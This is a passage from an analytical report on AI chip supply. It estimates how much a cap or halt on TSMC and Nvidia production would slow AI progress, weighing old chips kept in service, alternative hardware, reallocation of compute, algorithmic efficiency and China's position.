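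The backlog may not last either. If Nvidia eventually makes enough chips for everyone who is allowed to buy them, losing Chinese customers would reduce its sales and give it a reason to order fewer wafers. A ban on one country would substantially lower world AI chip production only in that case, and Huawei's extra output would offset part of the reduction.

### Keeping older chips in service

When new chips are scarce, owners can keep using old ones they would otherwise have replaced. In 2025 large cloud companies typically spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts, but chips can keep working after that.

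Some chips do break down. In 2024 Meta reported that faulty GPUs and GPU memory had interrupted the training of its largest Llama 3.1 model 220 times in 54 days, on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, faults would affect about 9% of the chips in a year. Technicians can repair or restart many of them, so fewer would fail permanently.

Electricity costs little compared with what an H100 can earn. If the chip and its share of the server and cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, a year's electricity costs about $1,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At March 2026 rental prices, the chip could earn about $20,000 in that year. Owners are more likely to retire a working chip because their data centre has limited power and a newer chip would do more with it. Rubin is 8.8 times as fast as the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. If it used three times as much power, replacing H100s with Rubins would almost triple the compute a data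 centre gets from the same supply. Owners who can't get Rubins have no reason to switch off their H100s.

Keeping old chips in use can't make up for much of a cut in supply at first, because most of the world's AI compute is new. According to Epoch AI, sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If they had always grown at that rate, chips more than five years old would make up about 1% of the compute ever sold.

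Suppose owners have 50 million H100e at the start of a year and expect to buy 80 million more, but a government cuts those purchases by 30%, or 24 million. If owners had planned to retire 1% of their stock and instead keep those chips, they retain 0.5 million H100e, which replaces 2% of the cut. Even if they had planned to retire 10%, keeping those chips would replace only 21% of the cut.

If sales stop growing, keeping old chips helps much more. In the next example, owners buy the same amount every year until retirements equal purchases. Amounts are in millions of H100e.

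| Situation | New chips per year | Years in service | Chips in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| 30% cut | 56 | 5 | 280 |
| 30% cut, chips kept longer | 56 | 7 | 392 |

Keeping chips for seven years instead of five would make up 93% of the lost stock, or about two-thirds if 9% of the remaining chips failed permanently each year. This would take years to build up, because owners first need a large stock of chips that are ready to retire. They would also need enough power to run hundreds of millions of H100e of old chips, which do less work per kilowatt than the new chips they can't buy.

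## Computing technologies other than the GPU

Keeping old Nvidia chips in service only stretches existing supply. New supply could also come from processors that multiply matrices differently, some of which need neither high-bandwidth memory (HBM) nor CoWoS packaging. A few already run commercial models, but most are useful only for inference, and several exist mainly in laboratories.

### Chips the size of a wafer

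Cerebras, an American company, makes each chip out of a whole silicon wafer. Its WSE-3 consists of 84 identical dies that another company would cut apart. Half of its area is SRAM, a very fast memory that ordinary processors contain only in small amounts. The weights stay in this memory while the inputs travel across the wafer, and each of 900,000 small cores multiplies the inputs it receives by the weights next to it. Cerebras therefore needs no HBM or CoWoS, but it still depends on TSMC, which makes the wafers on its 5-nanometre process.

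The main benefit is speed for each user. When a B300 serves one user, its memory bandwidth limits it to about 16 teraflops with 8-bit weights, less than half a per cent of its rated speed. The WSE-3 can read 21,000 terabytes per second, so in theory it can use all its arithmetic capacity even for a single user. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) puts that capacity at 15.6 petaflops. Cerebras advertises eight times as much, assuming that most multiplications involve zeros and the chip can skip them.

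OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark writes up to 2,000 tokens per second for each user on Cerebras hardware. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) gives about 100 tokens per second as a realistic speed for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, although that figure isn't for the same model. Cerebras's prospectus (2026) claims a smaller advantage, up to 15 times the speed of leading GPU systems on open-source models.

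The WSE-3's weak point is memory capacity. It holds 44 GB, less than a sixth of what a B300 holds. Xie and colleagues calculate that running DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, with a context of a million tokens takes at least 20 Cerebras systems, or about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Forty systems cost more than $20 million. For the price of 24 previous-generation systems, a customer could buy five Nvidia racks with about 100 times as much memory, which would serve far more users, though more slowly.

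Cerebras can't easily fix this. SRAM has almost stopped shrinking on newer processes, so the WSE-3 has only 10% more of it than its predecessor. Data also leaves the wafer at 150 GB per second, a sixth of the speed at which a Blackwell GPU exchanges data with others in its rack. Operators therefore give each wafer some of the model's layers and pass only small intermediate results between wafers. The slow links also hamper training, which requires chips to exchange much more data. Cerebras has trained models on its own chips, including a family of up to 13 billion parameters in 2023, but leading developers use its hardware for inference.

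Cerebras's newest system, the CS-4, has three wafers and runs them at twice the previous clock speed. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* points out that the wafer has the same transistor count, memory and manufacturing process as before. Each wafer also uses nearly twice as much power, around 43 kilowatts.

OpenAI has ordered 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity for delivery by 2028, enough at that power draw to run about 17,000 CS-4 wafers. In 8-bit arithmetic, they would equal roughly 270,000 H100e, or a little over 1% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2026 alone. If OpenAI used its option to raise the order to 2 gigawatts, the total would be about 700,000 H100e. Memory bandwidth is a misleading basis for comparison because the wafer can fetch data faster than it can process it. By that measure, 17,000 wafers would exceed Nvidia's entire expected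 2026 output many times over.

Cerebras is growing quickly but already can't meet demand. Zacks' *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* (2026) reports that the company's manufacturing capacity should rise more than tenfold during 2026 and that it has secured about 700 megawatts of data-centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027. In November, however, its chief executive said it lacked the capacity for a broad launch of OpenAI's faster service tier, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026).

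A cap on Nvidia would at first help Cerebras more than Google. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use TSMC's 4-nanometre process, a variant of the 5-nanometre process that Cerebras uses, so Cerebras could probably use much of the freed wafer capacity without a new design. It would get less compute from each wafer than Nvidia does, though. A wafer has room for about 60 Nvidia-sized dies. If only half of them worked, they would make 15 B300s, at two dies each, with a combined 8-bit speed of about 68 petaflops, compared with 31 for a CS-4 wafer. If HBM were scarce instead of wafers, Cerebras would add compute without reducing the memory available to other chipmakers, because its chips don't use HBM.

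Customers would still need some GPUs, because Cerebras's wafer is poorly suited to reading long prompts. CNA reports that Cerebras now uses AMD's GPUs for that work in its own cloud.

### Chips that store the whole model

Groq, another American company, developed a smaller chip that also relies on SRAM. Its LPU (language processing unit) sends data through rows of multipliers on a schedule that software sets in advance, so no part of the chip waits for memory. In *Nvidia*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) describe the current version, the LP30, as a single die that Samsung makes on a 4-nanometre process. It needs no HBM, advanced packaging or TSMC wafers.

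Groq is no longer an independent alternative to Nvidia. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire most of its staff. If a government capped only Nvidia's GPUs, Nvidia could respond by selling more LPUs, the chips based on Groq's technology. A cap on all of Nvidia's AI chips would cover LPUs too, and the Samsung production lines that make them would then be available to another designer.

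Each LP30 has 500 MB of memory and a rack contains 256 of them, according to Nvidia, which comes to 128 GB per rack. With weights stored in 4 bits, V4 Pro takes up 800 GB, so it would fill more than six racks before any users' conversations were stored. Nvidia therefore pairs LPUs with Rubin GPUs. The GPUs store the conversations and do the computation that refers back to them, while the LPUs hold the model's experts. Used this way, LPUs make GPUs more productive but can't replace them.

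Forecasts of LPU production differ widely.

| Source of the forecast | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* | several hundred thousand | twice as many |
| Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* | 1.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Ming-Chi Kuo, in GMT8 Press' *Guo Mingqi* (2026) | 4–5 million over both years | |

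Nvidia's orders from Samsung suggest that the higher figures for 2026 are overstated. In March, TrendForce's *Samsung Groq Orders May Jump ~70% to 15K Wafers* (2026) reported a rise from about 9,000 wafers to 15,000. The LP30 is almost as large as a die can be, so 15,000 wafers would yield at most about 900,000 chips, and 1.5 million chips would take at least 25,000 wafers. Nvidia may have ordered more since. At 1.2 petaflops each, even 4 million LPUs would equal about 2.4 million H100e, roughly a tenth of Nvidia's expected output for 2026.

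The next version, the LP40, will use TSMC's 3-nanometre process and a type of CoWoS, so it will compete for the same inputs as Nvidia's GPUs. The first LPU is more relevant to a shortage. GlobalFoundries made it on a 14-nanometre process, and Groq rated it at 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, more than the 624 trillion of Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from the same year. A Chinese designer could try something similar at SMIC to get around China's shortage of HBM, as Huawei has done by using cheaper memory. But each LPU holds only 230 MB, so V4 Pro would need about 3,500 of them. Groq's history also suggests that such projects take time. Its second LPU never reached the market because the links between chips didn't work at the intended speed.

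Taalas goes further and builds the weights of one model into the chip's wiring. The circuit for each weight always multiplies by the same number, so the chip never has to fetch it. Its HC1 chip measures 815 square millimetres and is made on TSMC's 6-nanometre process. Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens per second for each user on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. On the same model, Cerebras reaches about 2,000 and Groq about 600, according to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, whose author has worked for Taalas. He says the speed is real but that compressing the weights to 3 to 6 bits clearly made the model worse. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the chip a technology demonstrator.

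A Taalas chip can't train a model or run any model other than the one wired into it. To limit the cost of a new model, Taalas changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers, which takes about two months of preparation, according to SiliconANGLE. Its second chip is meant for models of about 20 billion parameters. V4 Pro would need 80 chips of that capacity, and since each would hold different weights, Taalas would have to prepare 80 versions. A developer that replaces its main model every six months would get little use out of the chips, but they would stay useful for longer if a shortage of training compute slowed the release of new models.

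In August 2026 AMD (2026) agreed to buy Taalas and said it planned to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. Neither company has announced production volumes. TSMC makes the HC1, so a cap on all of TSMC's AI chips would cover it too.

### Calculating with currents and light

Analog chips multiply inside the memory. Each memory cell represents a weight by how easily it conducts electricity. When the chip applies an input to the cell as a voltage, the current that flows is the product of the input and the weight, and currents that meet in one wire add up. A grid of cells can therefore multiply an input vector by a whole matrix in one step without moving the weights. These chips can be made with older manufacturing processes and don't need HBM.

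But currents are noisy, cells drift over time, and the circuits that convert currents back into digital numbers use much of the energy saved. Rewriting the cells is slow and wears them out. That rules out most training, which changes every weight thousands of times. It also complicates inference, because some of the numbers a language model multiplies change with every conversation.

In one of the largest demonstrations of analog chips, published in 2023, IBM ran a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights on five 14-nanometre chips, with accuracy close to that of ordinary software. At the same nine million weights per chip, V4 Pro would need almost 180,000 chips. Companies sell analog chips for small devices. Witmem, a Chinese firm, has sold them for voice recognition in products such as earphones.

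Researchers at Peking University drew attention in 2025 by saying their analog method could achieve 1,000 times the throughput of leading digital processors at the same precision. They projected this advantage for larger problems after solving equations with 16-by-16 matrices. Their method inverts matrices, which is useful in wireless networks, while language models mostly multiply them. The achievement was precision, which had long been the weakness of analog computing, and it doesn't show that China can make an analog AI chip for large models.

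Photonic processors compute with light instead of electric current. A typical design encodes the inputs as the brightness of light beams, dims each beam according to a weight, and adds up the light with a detector. The optical parts can be made without the latest chip factories. But the weights still have to come from ordinary electronic memory, so a photonic processor for large models might need HBM as much as a GPU does.

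Lightmatter, an American company, reported in 2025 that its photonic processor had run standard image and language models almost as accurately as ordinary chips. The processor performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using about 80 watts. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 15 times that speed and does roughly 1.7 times as many operations per watt. The test was an advance because earlier optical chips had mostly handled toy problems, but it gave buyers no reason to choose the photonic processor over a GPU.

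Chinese laboratories are among the leaders in optical computing. Tsinghua University's Taichi chip, published in 2024, reached a reported 160 trillion operations per second per watt, more than 50 times an H100's rated 8-bit efficiency. It ran a network with about 14 million parameters that sorted handwritten characters into 1,623 classes with 92% accuracy. Lightelligence, a Shanghai company, has published a processor that multiplies 64-by-64 matrices up to a billion times per second, or about 8 trillion operations per second. That is 0.4% of an H100's 8-bit speed. Lightmatter and Lightelligence also develop optical links between ordinary chips. These links are likely to matter sooner than optical computing, but they make GPUs work better together and so add to demand for GPUs.

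Turning these devices into a chip for large models would take a new design, software, a manufacturing process and several rounds of correction. Analog or photonic processors therefore probably could not replace even 0.1% of Nvidia's compute within three years.

### Brain-inspired and quantum computers

Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. Their artificial neurons keep values in local memory and send a signal, or spike, only when a value crosses a threshold. The chip adds up the weights of only the connections on which spikes arrive. This saves energy when few neurons are active, but in ordinary language models most are, so developers have to redesign the models to get this saving.

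Intel built its largest system of this kind, Hala Point, for research. It contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and is rated at 20 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, about as much as ten H100s. In 2025 researchers ran a specially designed language model with 370 million parameters on Loihi 2. They reported up to three times the throughput of a comparable model on a small GPU for portable devices, with half the energy. That is promising for robots and sensors, but V4 Pro has more than 4,000 times as many parameters.

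IBM's NorthPole also takes ideas from the brain, but it does ordinary digital arithmetic and its design is closer to an LPU's than to a nerve cell's. It is a better guide to what older factories could do, because it uses a 12-nanometre process and no external memory. In 2024 IBM ran a three-billion-parameter model on 16 NorthPole chips, which together produced about 28,000 tokens per second on 672 watts. Holding V4 Pro in the same way would take about 8,500 chips, far more than IBM has made.

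Quantum computers are unsuited to this workload. They can be much faster than conventional computers at problems with a suitable mathematical structure, such as breaking certain codes, but multiplying a large table of ordinary numbers isn't one of them. The machine first has to load every number, and measuring the result reveals only a small part of the information it contains. In 2023 Hoefler, Häner and Troyer estimated that a future quantum computer with 10,000 error-corrected qubits, far beyond existing machines, could take in about one gigabit per second. At that rate, reading V4 Pro's weights once would take almost two hours. The memory of a single B300 delivers data 64,000 times as fast.

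### GPUs from older factories

Older manufacturing processes are a more practical source of replacements, because engineers already know how to make GPUs with them. The table shows how many of Nvidia's earlier chips would match 100,000 B300s. The A100 came out in 2020 and the V100 in 2017. The figures use Nvidia's power ratings and its ratings for 16-bit arithmetic, because the V100 has no fast mode for 8-bit matrix arithmetic.

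| | B300 | A100 | V100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 4-nanometre class | 7-nanometre | 12-nanometre |
| Petaflops per chip | 2.25 | 0.312 | 0.125 |
| Chips needed | 100,000 | 720,000 | 1.8 million |
| Power for the chips | 140 MW | 290 MW | 540 MW |
| Power for complete servers | 180 MW | 590 MW | 790 MW |
| HBM in the chips | 29 million GB | 58 million GB | 58 million GB |

Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* counts an A100 as about 0.32 H100e in 8-bit arithmetic, which gives the same number of A100s. The gap in power is wider for complete servers because seven times as many chips need many more ordinary processors, fans and network cards.

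The real number would be even higher, since chips in larger groups spend more time waiting for each other. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, its H100s ran at 43% of their rated speed in a group of 8,192 and 41% in a group of 16,384. If every further doubling reduced speed by the same proportion, the A100s would lose about 13% of their speed, and matching the B300s would take roughly 830,000 A100s and 670 megawatts. A Rubin chip is almost four times as fast as a B300 in 8-bit arithmetic, so replacing 100,000 Rubins would take about 2.8 million A100s even without this loss.

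Chips made on an older process therefore avoid the shortage of advanced wafers, but they use much more power and are still limited by the shortage of memory. Nvidia also sold an A100 with half as much memory, but 720,000 of those would still contain as much HBM as the B300s. That is over 80% of the HBM in all the Ascend 950DTs that Huawei can make from Chinese memory in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. China could make the processors for a large fleet of A100-class chips long before it had enough memory for them. If a cap on TSMC's most advanced chips left memory makers with spare HBM, older processes would be a more serious substitute, although designing a new chip for one would still take about two years.

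### Gaming cards, ordinary processors and training over the internet

Gaming GPUs use the cheaper memory of graphics cards and need no advanced packaging. Nvidia's RTX 4090, from 2022, is rated at about a third of an H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Around 680,000 of them would match the rated speed of 100,000 B300s and use about 310 megawatts. Many researchers rely on gaming GPUs. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects 6,557 mentions of the 4090 in papers published in 2026, compared with 9,823 of the H100 and H200 combined. Mentions of the old V100 fell by a third.

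Estimates of AI compute mostly ignore gaming cards. Epoch AI, for instance, leaves them out of its count of Nvidia's sales. If a government capped only data-centre chips, Nvidia could sell AI developers more gaming cards instead. The US government saw this risk early and restricted exports of the RTX 4090 to China in 2023. But switching to gaming cards would not avoid a limit on TSMC's total output, because they use its advanced wafers too.

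They are also much less useful for large models than their speed suggests. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, and training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights and the values used to update them. One card can train a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, while a trillion-parameter model would have to be spread over almost 700 cards. The cards exchange data at about 32 GB per second, compared with 900 for a Blackwell GPU in a rack, so they would spend most of their time waiting for data.

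Ordinary server processors (CPUs) can hold large models in cheap memory but read them slowly. Intel's fastest memory option for servers provides about 0.84 terabytes per second, around a tenth of a B300's bandwidth. Ten such processors could generate answers about as fast as one B300, but they would use more than three times the power and be much slower than the B300 at processing prompts and training. CPUs are a reasonable choice for small models and occasional use.

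Volunteers and start-ups have tried to combine such hardware over the internet. For inference, the Petals project split a 176-billion-parameter model between consumer GPUs in different places and produced about one token per second, which is slower than most people read. If the sites rarely communicate, training across long distances works better than one might expect. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps before the sites average their changes.

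In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s. The chips spent 96% of their time computing when all the sites were in the United States, and 83% when the sites were on three continents. Distance therefore wasted between 4% and 17% of the compute, much less than the penalty for using old chips. But the run took only about a 600th as much computation as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, and each site had fast data-centre chips that could hold the whole model. Ryabinin and colleagues have trained a model with one billion parameters on weaker hardware, including Nvidia's small T4 chips with internet links below 200 megabits per second.

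Distributed training lets a developer use chips scattered over many small sites, which makes smuggled or older chips somewhat more valuable and large data centres less necessary. It can weaken a rule that depends on finding big clusters, but because it doesn't create any compute, it hardly changes the effect of a limit on chip production.

### Which technologies share Nvidia's bottlenecks

The table includes the large cloud companies' custom chips for comparison. The last column is a judgement about what each technology could supply by the end of 2029.

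| Technology | Nvidia's bottlenecks it shares | Inference | Training | Possible scale by 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU, Trainium and similar chips | TSMC wafers, HBM, CoWoS | Yes | Yes | Millions of chips a year |
| GPUs on older processes | HBM, advanced packaging | Yes | Yes, with 3–4 times the power | Depends on spare HBM |
| Gaming GPUs | TSMC wafers | Small and medium models | Small models | Millions of cards, inefficiently used |
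| Cerebras | TSMC wafers | Yes, very fast but costly | Possible, little used | Tens of thousands of wafers |
| Taalas | TSMC wafers | One fixed model per chip | No | No announced volume |
| Groq LP30 | None, but Nvidia controls it | Yes, mostly alongside GPUs | No | Millions of chips |
| Server CPUs | Some use TSMC wafers | Small models | Impractical | Many exist, but they are slow |
| Analog chips | None | Small models | Hardly | Negligible for large models |
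| Photonic processors | Probably HBM | Small models | Not at scale | Negligible |
| Neuromorphic chips | Some use advanced wafers | Small, redesigned models | Not at scale | Negligible |
| Quantum computers | None | No | No | None |

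## Whether fewer chips would mean slower AI progress

Huawei and the alternative technologies could replace very little of TSMC's output in the next few years, so the world would get far less new compute if TSMC stopped production. But AI progress might slow much less than chip production, because AI companies would keep the chips they have, and they keep finding ways to get more out of each one.

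### If TSMC stopped at the end of 2026

A cut in yearly production slows the growth of the installed stock without shrinking it. Suppose the world has 38 million H100e at the end of 2026 and Nvidia would add another 48 million in 2027. If a government cut that addition by 30%, the stock would still grow by about 90% that year, instead of about 130%.

A complete halt is easier to follow year by year. The scenario below is arithmetic on published estimates, not a forecast. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the stock at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to add 23 million during the year, for a total of at least 38 million. That total excludes other designers' 2026 production. Google's TPUs alone added about 3 million in the second and third quarters, so the true stock is probably above 45 million.

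TSMC then stops making AI accelerators for all customers, while Huawei continues production. For Huawei, the table uses 1 million H100e a year in 2027 and 2028 and 15 million in 2030, which is the middle of Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic range. For Nvidia without a halt, it uses Epoch AI's figure of nearly 100 million for 2028 and assumes output stays at that level afterwards. The values for Huawei in 2029 and Nvidia in 2027 are interpolations. All amounts are in millions of H100e.

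| Year | Huawei's output | Nvidia's output without a halt | Stock at year's end with the halt | Stock at year's end without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | – | – | 38 | 38 |
| 2027 | 1 | 48 | 39 | 87 |
| 2028 | 1 | 100 | 40 | 188 |
| 2029 | 4 | 100 | 44 | 292 |
| 2030 | 15 | 100 | 59 | 407 |

Over the four years, Huawei makes 21 million H100e. That is more than half of the world's starting stock, but only 6% of the 348 million that Nvidia would have made. In the first two years, Huawei makes little more than 1% of what Nvidia would have made in that time. Including the lost output of Google, Amazon and AMD would lower both percentages.

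Old chips also break down. If 9% of the original stock failed permanently each year, which is probably too pessimistic, the total would drop to about 33 million by the end of 2028 before Huawei's output raised it again.

### Moving chips between training, experiments and inference

A lab with a fixed number of chips can still train bigger models by taking chips from other work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, which produce the released models, and the other 90% went into experiments. Chinese companies seem to divide their compute similarly.

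Research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so final training runs may use only about 5% of the total. If OpenAI raised that share to 50%, it could train a model with ten times as much compute on the same chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase would sustain that trend for almost a year and a half.

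OpenAI could do this only once. Chips taken off inference would stop earning money, and fewer experiments would mean fewer improvements to the next model. AI agents that write code for researchers also need chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for such coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

AI companies may find it easiest to reduce the number of chips they use for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins probably explain part of the fall. The rest would come from smaller models and better software, which let the same chips serve more people.

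### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much training compute a model needs to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer who needed 30,000 chips to train a model will then need only 10,000 to train an equally good one. The gains come from better model designs, training methods and data. Because these gains don't require a factory, they are the most important substitute for new chips.

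Nobody knows precisely how fast efficiency improves. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year when dataset size and model size stay fixed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate about 3.5-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

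*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute improves capability, and attributes the rest of the improvement to efficiency. Its central estimate is that efficiency grows sixfold a year, but estimates from the three families ranged from no gain to 50-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He includes gains from post-training, which most other estimates leave out.

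The highest figure, about 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by MIRI, a research institute that advocates an international halt to advanced AI development. The figure is for catching up, or how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Developers who are catching up can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. Developers at the frontier can't do this in the same way.

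The last column of the table shows what each estimate would mean if compute stopped growing, assuming that it normally triples every year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on compute grows at close to that rate, while Anthropic's grows fourfold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, compute multiplied by efficiency would normally grow ninefold in a year. With fixed compute, that growth would take two years.

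| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time needed for a normal year's progress on fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 3.3 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.9 years |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 1.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.6 years |
| Anson Ho | 10-fold | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, catching up only | 60-fold | 1.3 years |

A halt would therefore make progress take between 1.3 and 3.3 times as long. Ho and colleagues' own capability scale implies a similar slowdown. The best models improved by 0.55 points a year on that scale, and efficiency alone would have provided about 0.3, so the same progress would take 1.8 times as long. One participant in an online debate about a hardware pause guessed that ending all chip production would make superhuman AI take 1.3 to 3 times as long to reach.

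These modest numbers share a weakness. They treat efficiency as something that would keep improving at its old pace after compute stopped growing.

### Whether better algorithms need more chips

Some efficiency gains appear only when a developer uses a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations of that period from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. The innovations they tested, together with others from the literature, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain.

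Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes whose benefit grows with scale. One was the move from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data. In one experiment, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy performance target and 29 times at a harder one that took more compute. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

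If they are right, much of the progress that looks like steady invention came from growing compute, which made a few inventions more valuable. A halt would stop that part, although developers would keep the gains they already have at today's scale. But Anson Ho points out that the experiments were tiny and that the result depends on extending their trends across five orders of magnitude of compute. He also notes that AI improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

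Developers also need compute to find new methods, because they have to test ideas, sometimes on large models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments. In its first model, they can do so quite easily. Its second model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and in that model extra researchers are almost useless without extra compute. The data are not sufficient to determine which model is right.

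Whitfill and colleagues take the second view to its limit and treat experiments as the only input to efficiency research. If A is efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments, they assume:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. Suppose both equal 1, which fits Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate that efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. If E stops growing, efficiency rises by the same amount every year instead of multiplying. Efficiency that had been tripling each year would reach 5.4 times its starting level after four years, not 81 times. If compute were also fixed, AI would make about as much progress in those four years as it now makes in nine months, compared with two years' worth if efficiency had kept tripling.

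In this model, compute growth only has to slow down to cause long delays. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to the time horizon used by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Using OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, they projected that AI would complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years.

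The dates are probably too late, because they extend a trend of time horizons doubling every seven months, and Ho and colleagues mention evidence that the doubling time fell to about four months in 2024. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems take over the research and speed it up without more chips.

A self-sustaining acceleration matters more for a halt than any other possibility, because once it began, a freeze on chips would no longer be enough to slow AI down. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI speeding up its own progress with no growth in compute or human staff. They calculate that it would require each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The current figure is around 9%, by a very rough estimate, and has been rising.

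AI agents doing research would need chips to run and to carry out experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI systems replacing human researchers but leaves out experimental compute, and acknowledges that a shortage of it could still hold progress back. So a halt would probably delay progress much longer if imposed before AI can do most of the research than if imposed afterwards.

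### What DeepSeek achieved with fewer chips

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a developer doing well with limited hardware. In 2024 it trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, a modified version of Nvidia's H100. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta had used about 31 million H100-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier. V3 did about as well or better on most tests. DeepSeek saved compute by using only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters for each token and by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

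The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and earlier research and experiments usually take far more compute. Meta's model was also an inefficient design for its time. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei argued that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was in line with the normal fall in training costs over that time. He added that companies typically respond to better efficiency by spending more on training, because a smarter model is so valuable to them.

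Chip scarcity seems to have changed what Chinese researchers work on. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the export controls of October 2022, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them by changing only a few parameters. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers also made more working copies of open-source language-model projects, and the increase was much larger than among American developers. The timing fits a response to the controls but doesn't prove one, since interest in efficient AI was growing everywhere.

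Chinese developers don't describe efficiency as a full replacement for chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek wrote in its V3.2 report at the end of 2025 that the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because it was trained with less compute. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. These companies benefit if others blame their shortcomings on American policy, but DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips suggests that the shortage is real.

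Money limits Chinese developers as well. According to Epoch AI's Anson Ho, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, they might not have been able to buy as many as their American competitors.

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That average is smaller than the difference in hardware would suggest. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China. If compute and efficiency each triple every year, and both countries use equally good methods, that difference should put China almost 11 months behind.

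Chinese developers probably make up the difference by learning from published research and distilling American models. They may also concentrate their chips on fewer projects. On the same assumptions, halving China's compute again would add only about four months to the lag. The restrictions on foreign data centres that Washington issued in November 2026 are too recent for the seven-month average to include their effects.

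This success depends partly on other developers being ahead. If the leading American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and might slow down too, even if they had as many chips as before. MIRI's 60-fold figure is therefore weak evidence of how fast China could advance past the frontier on its own.

### When production resumes

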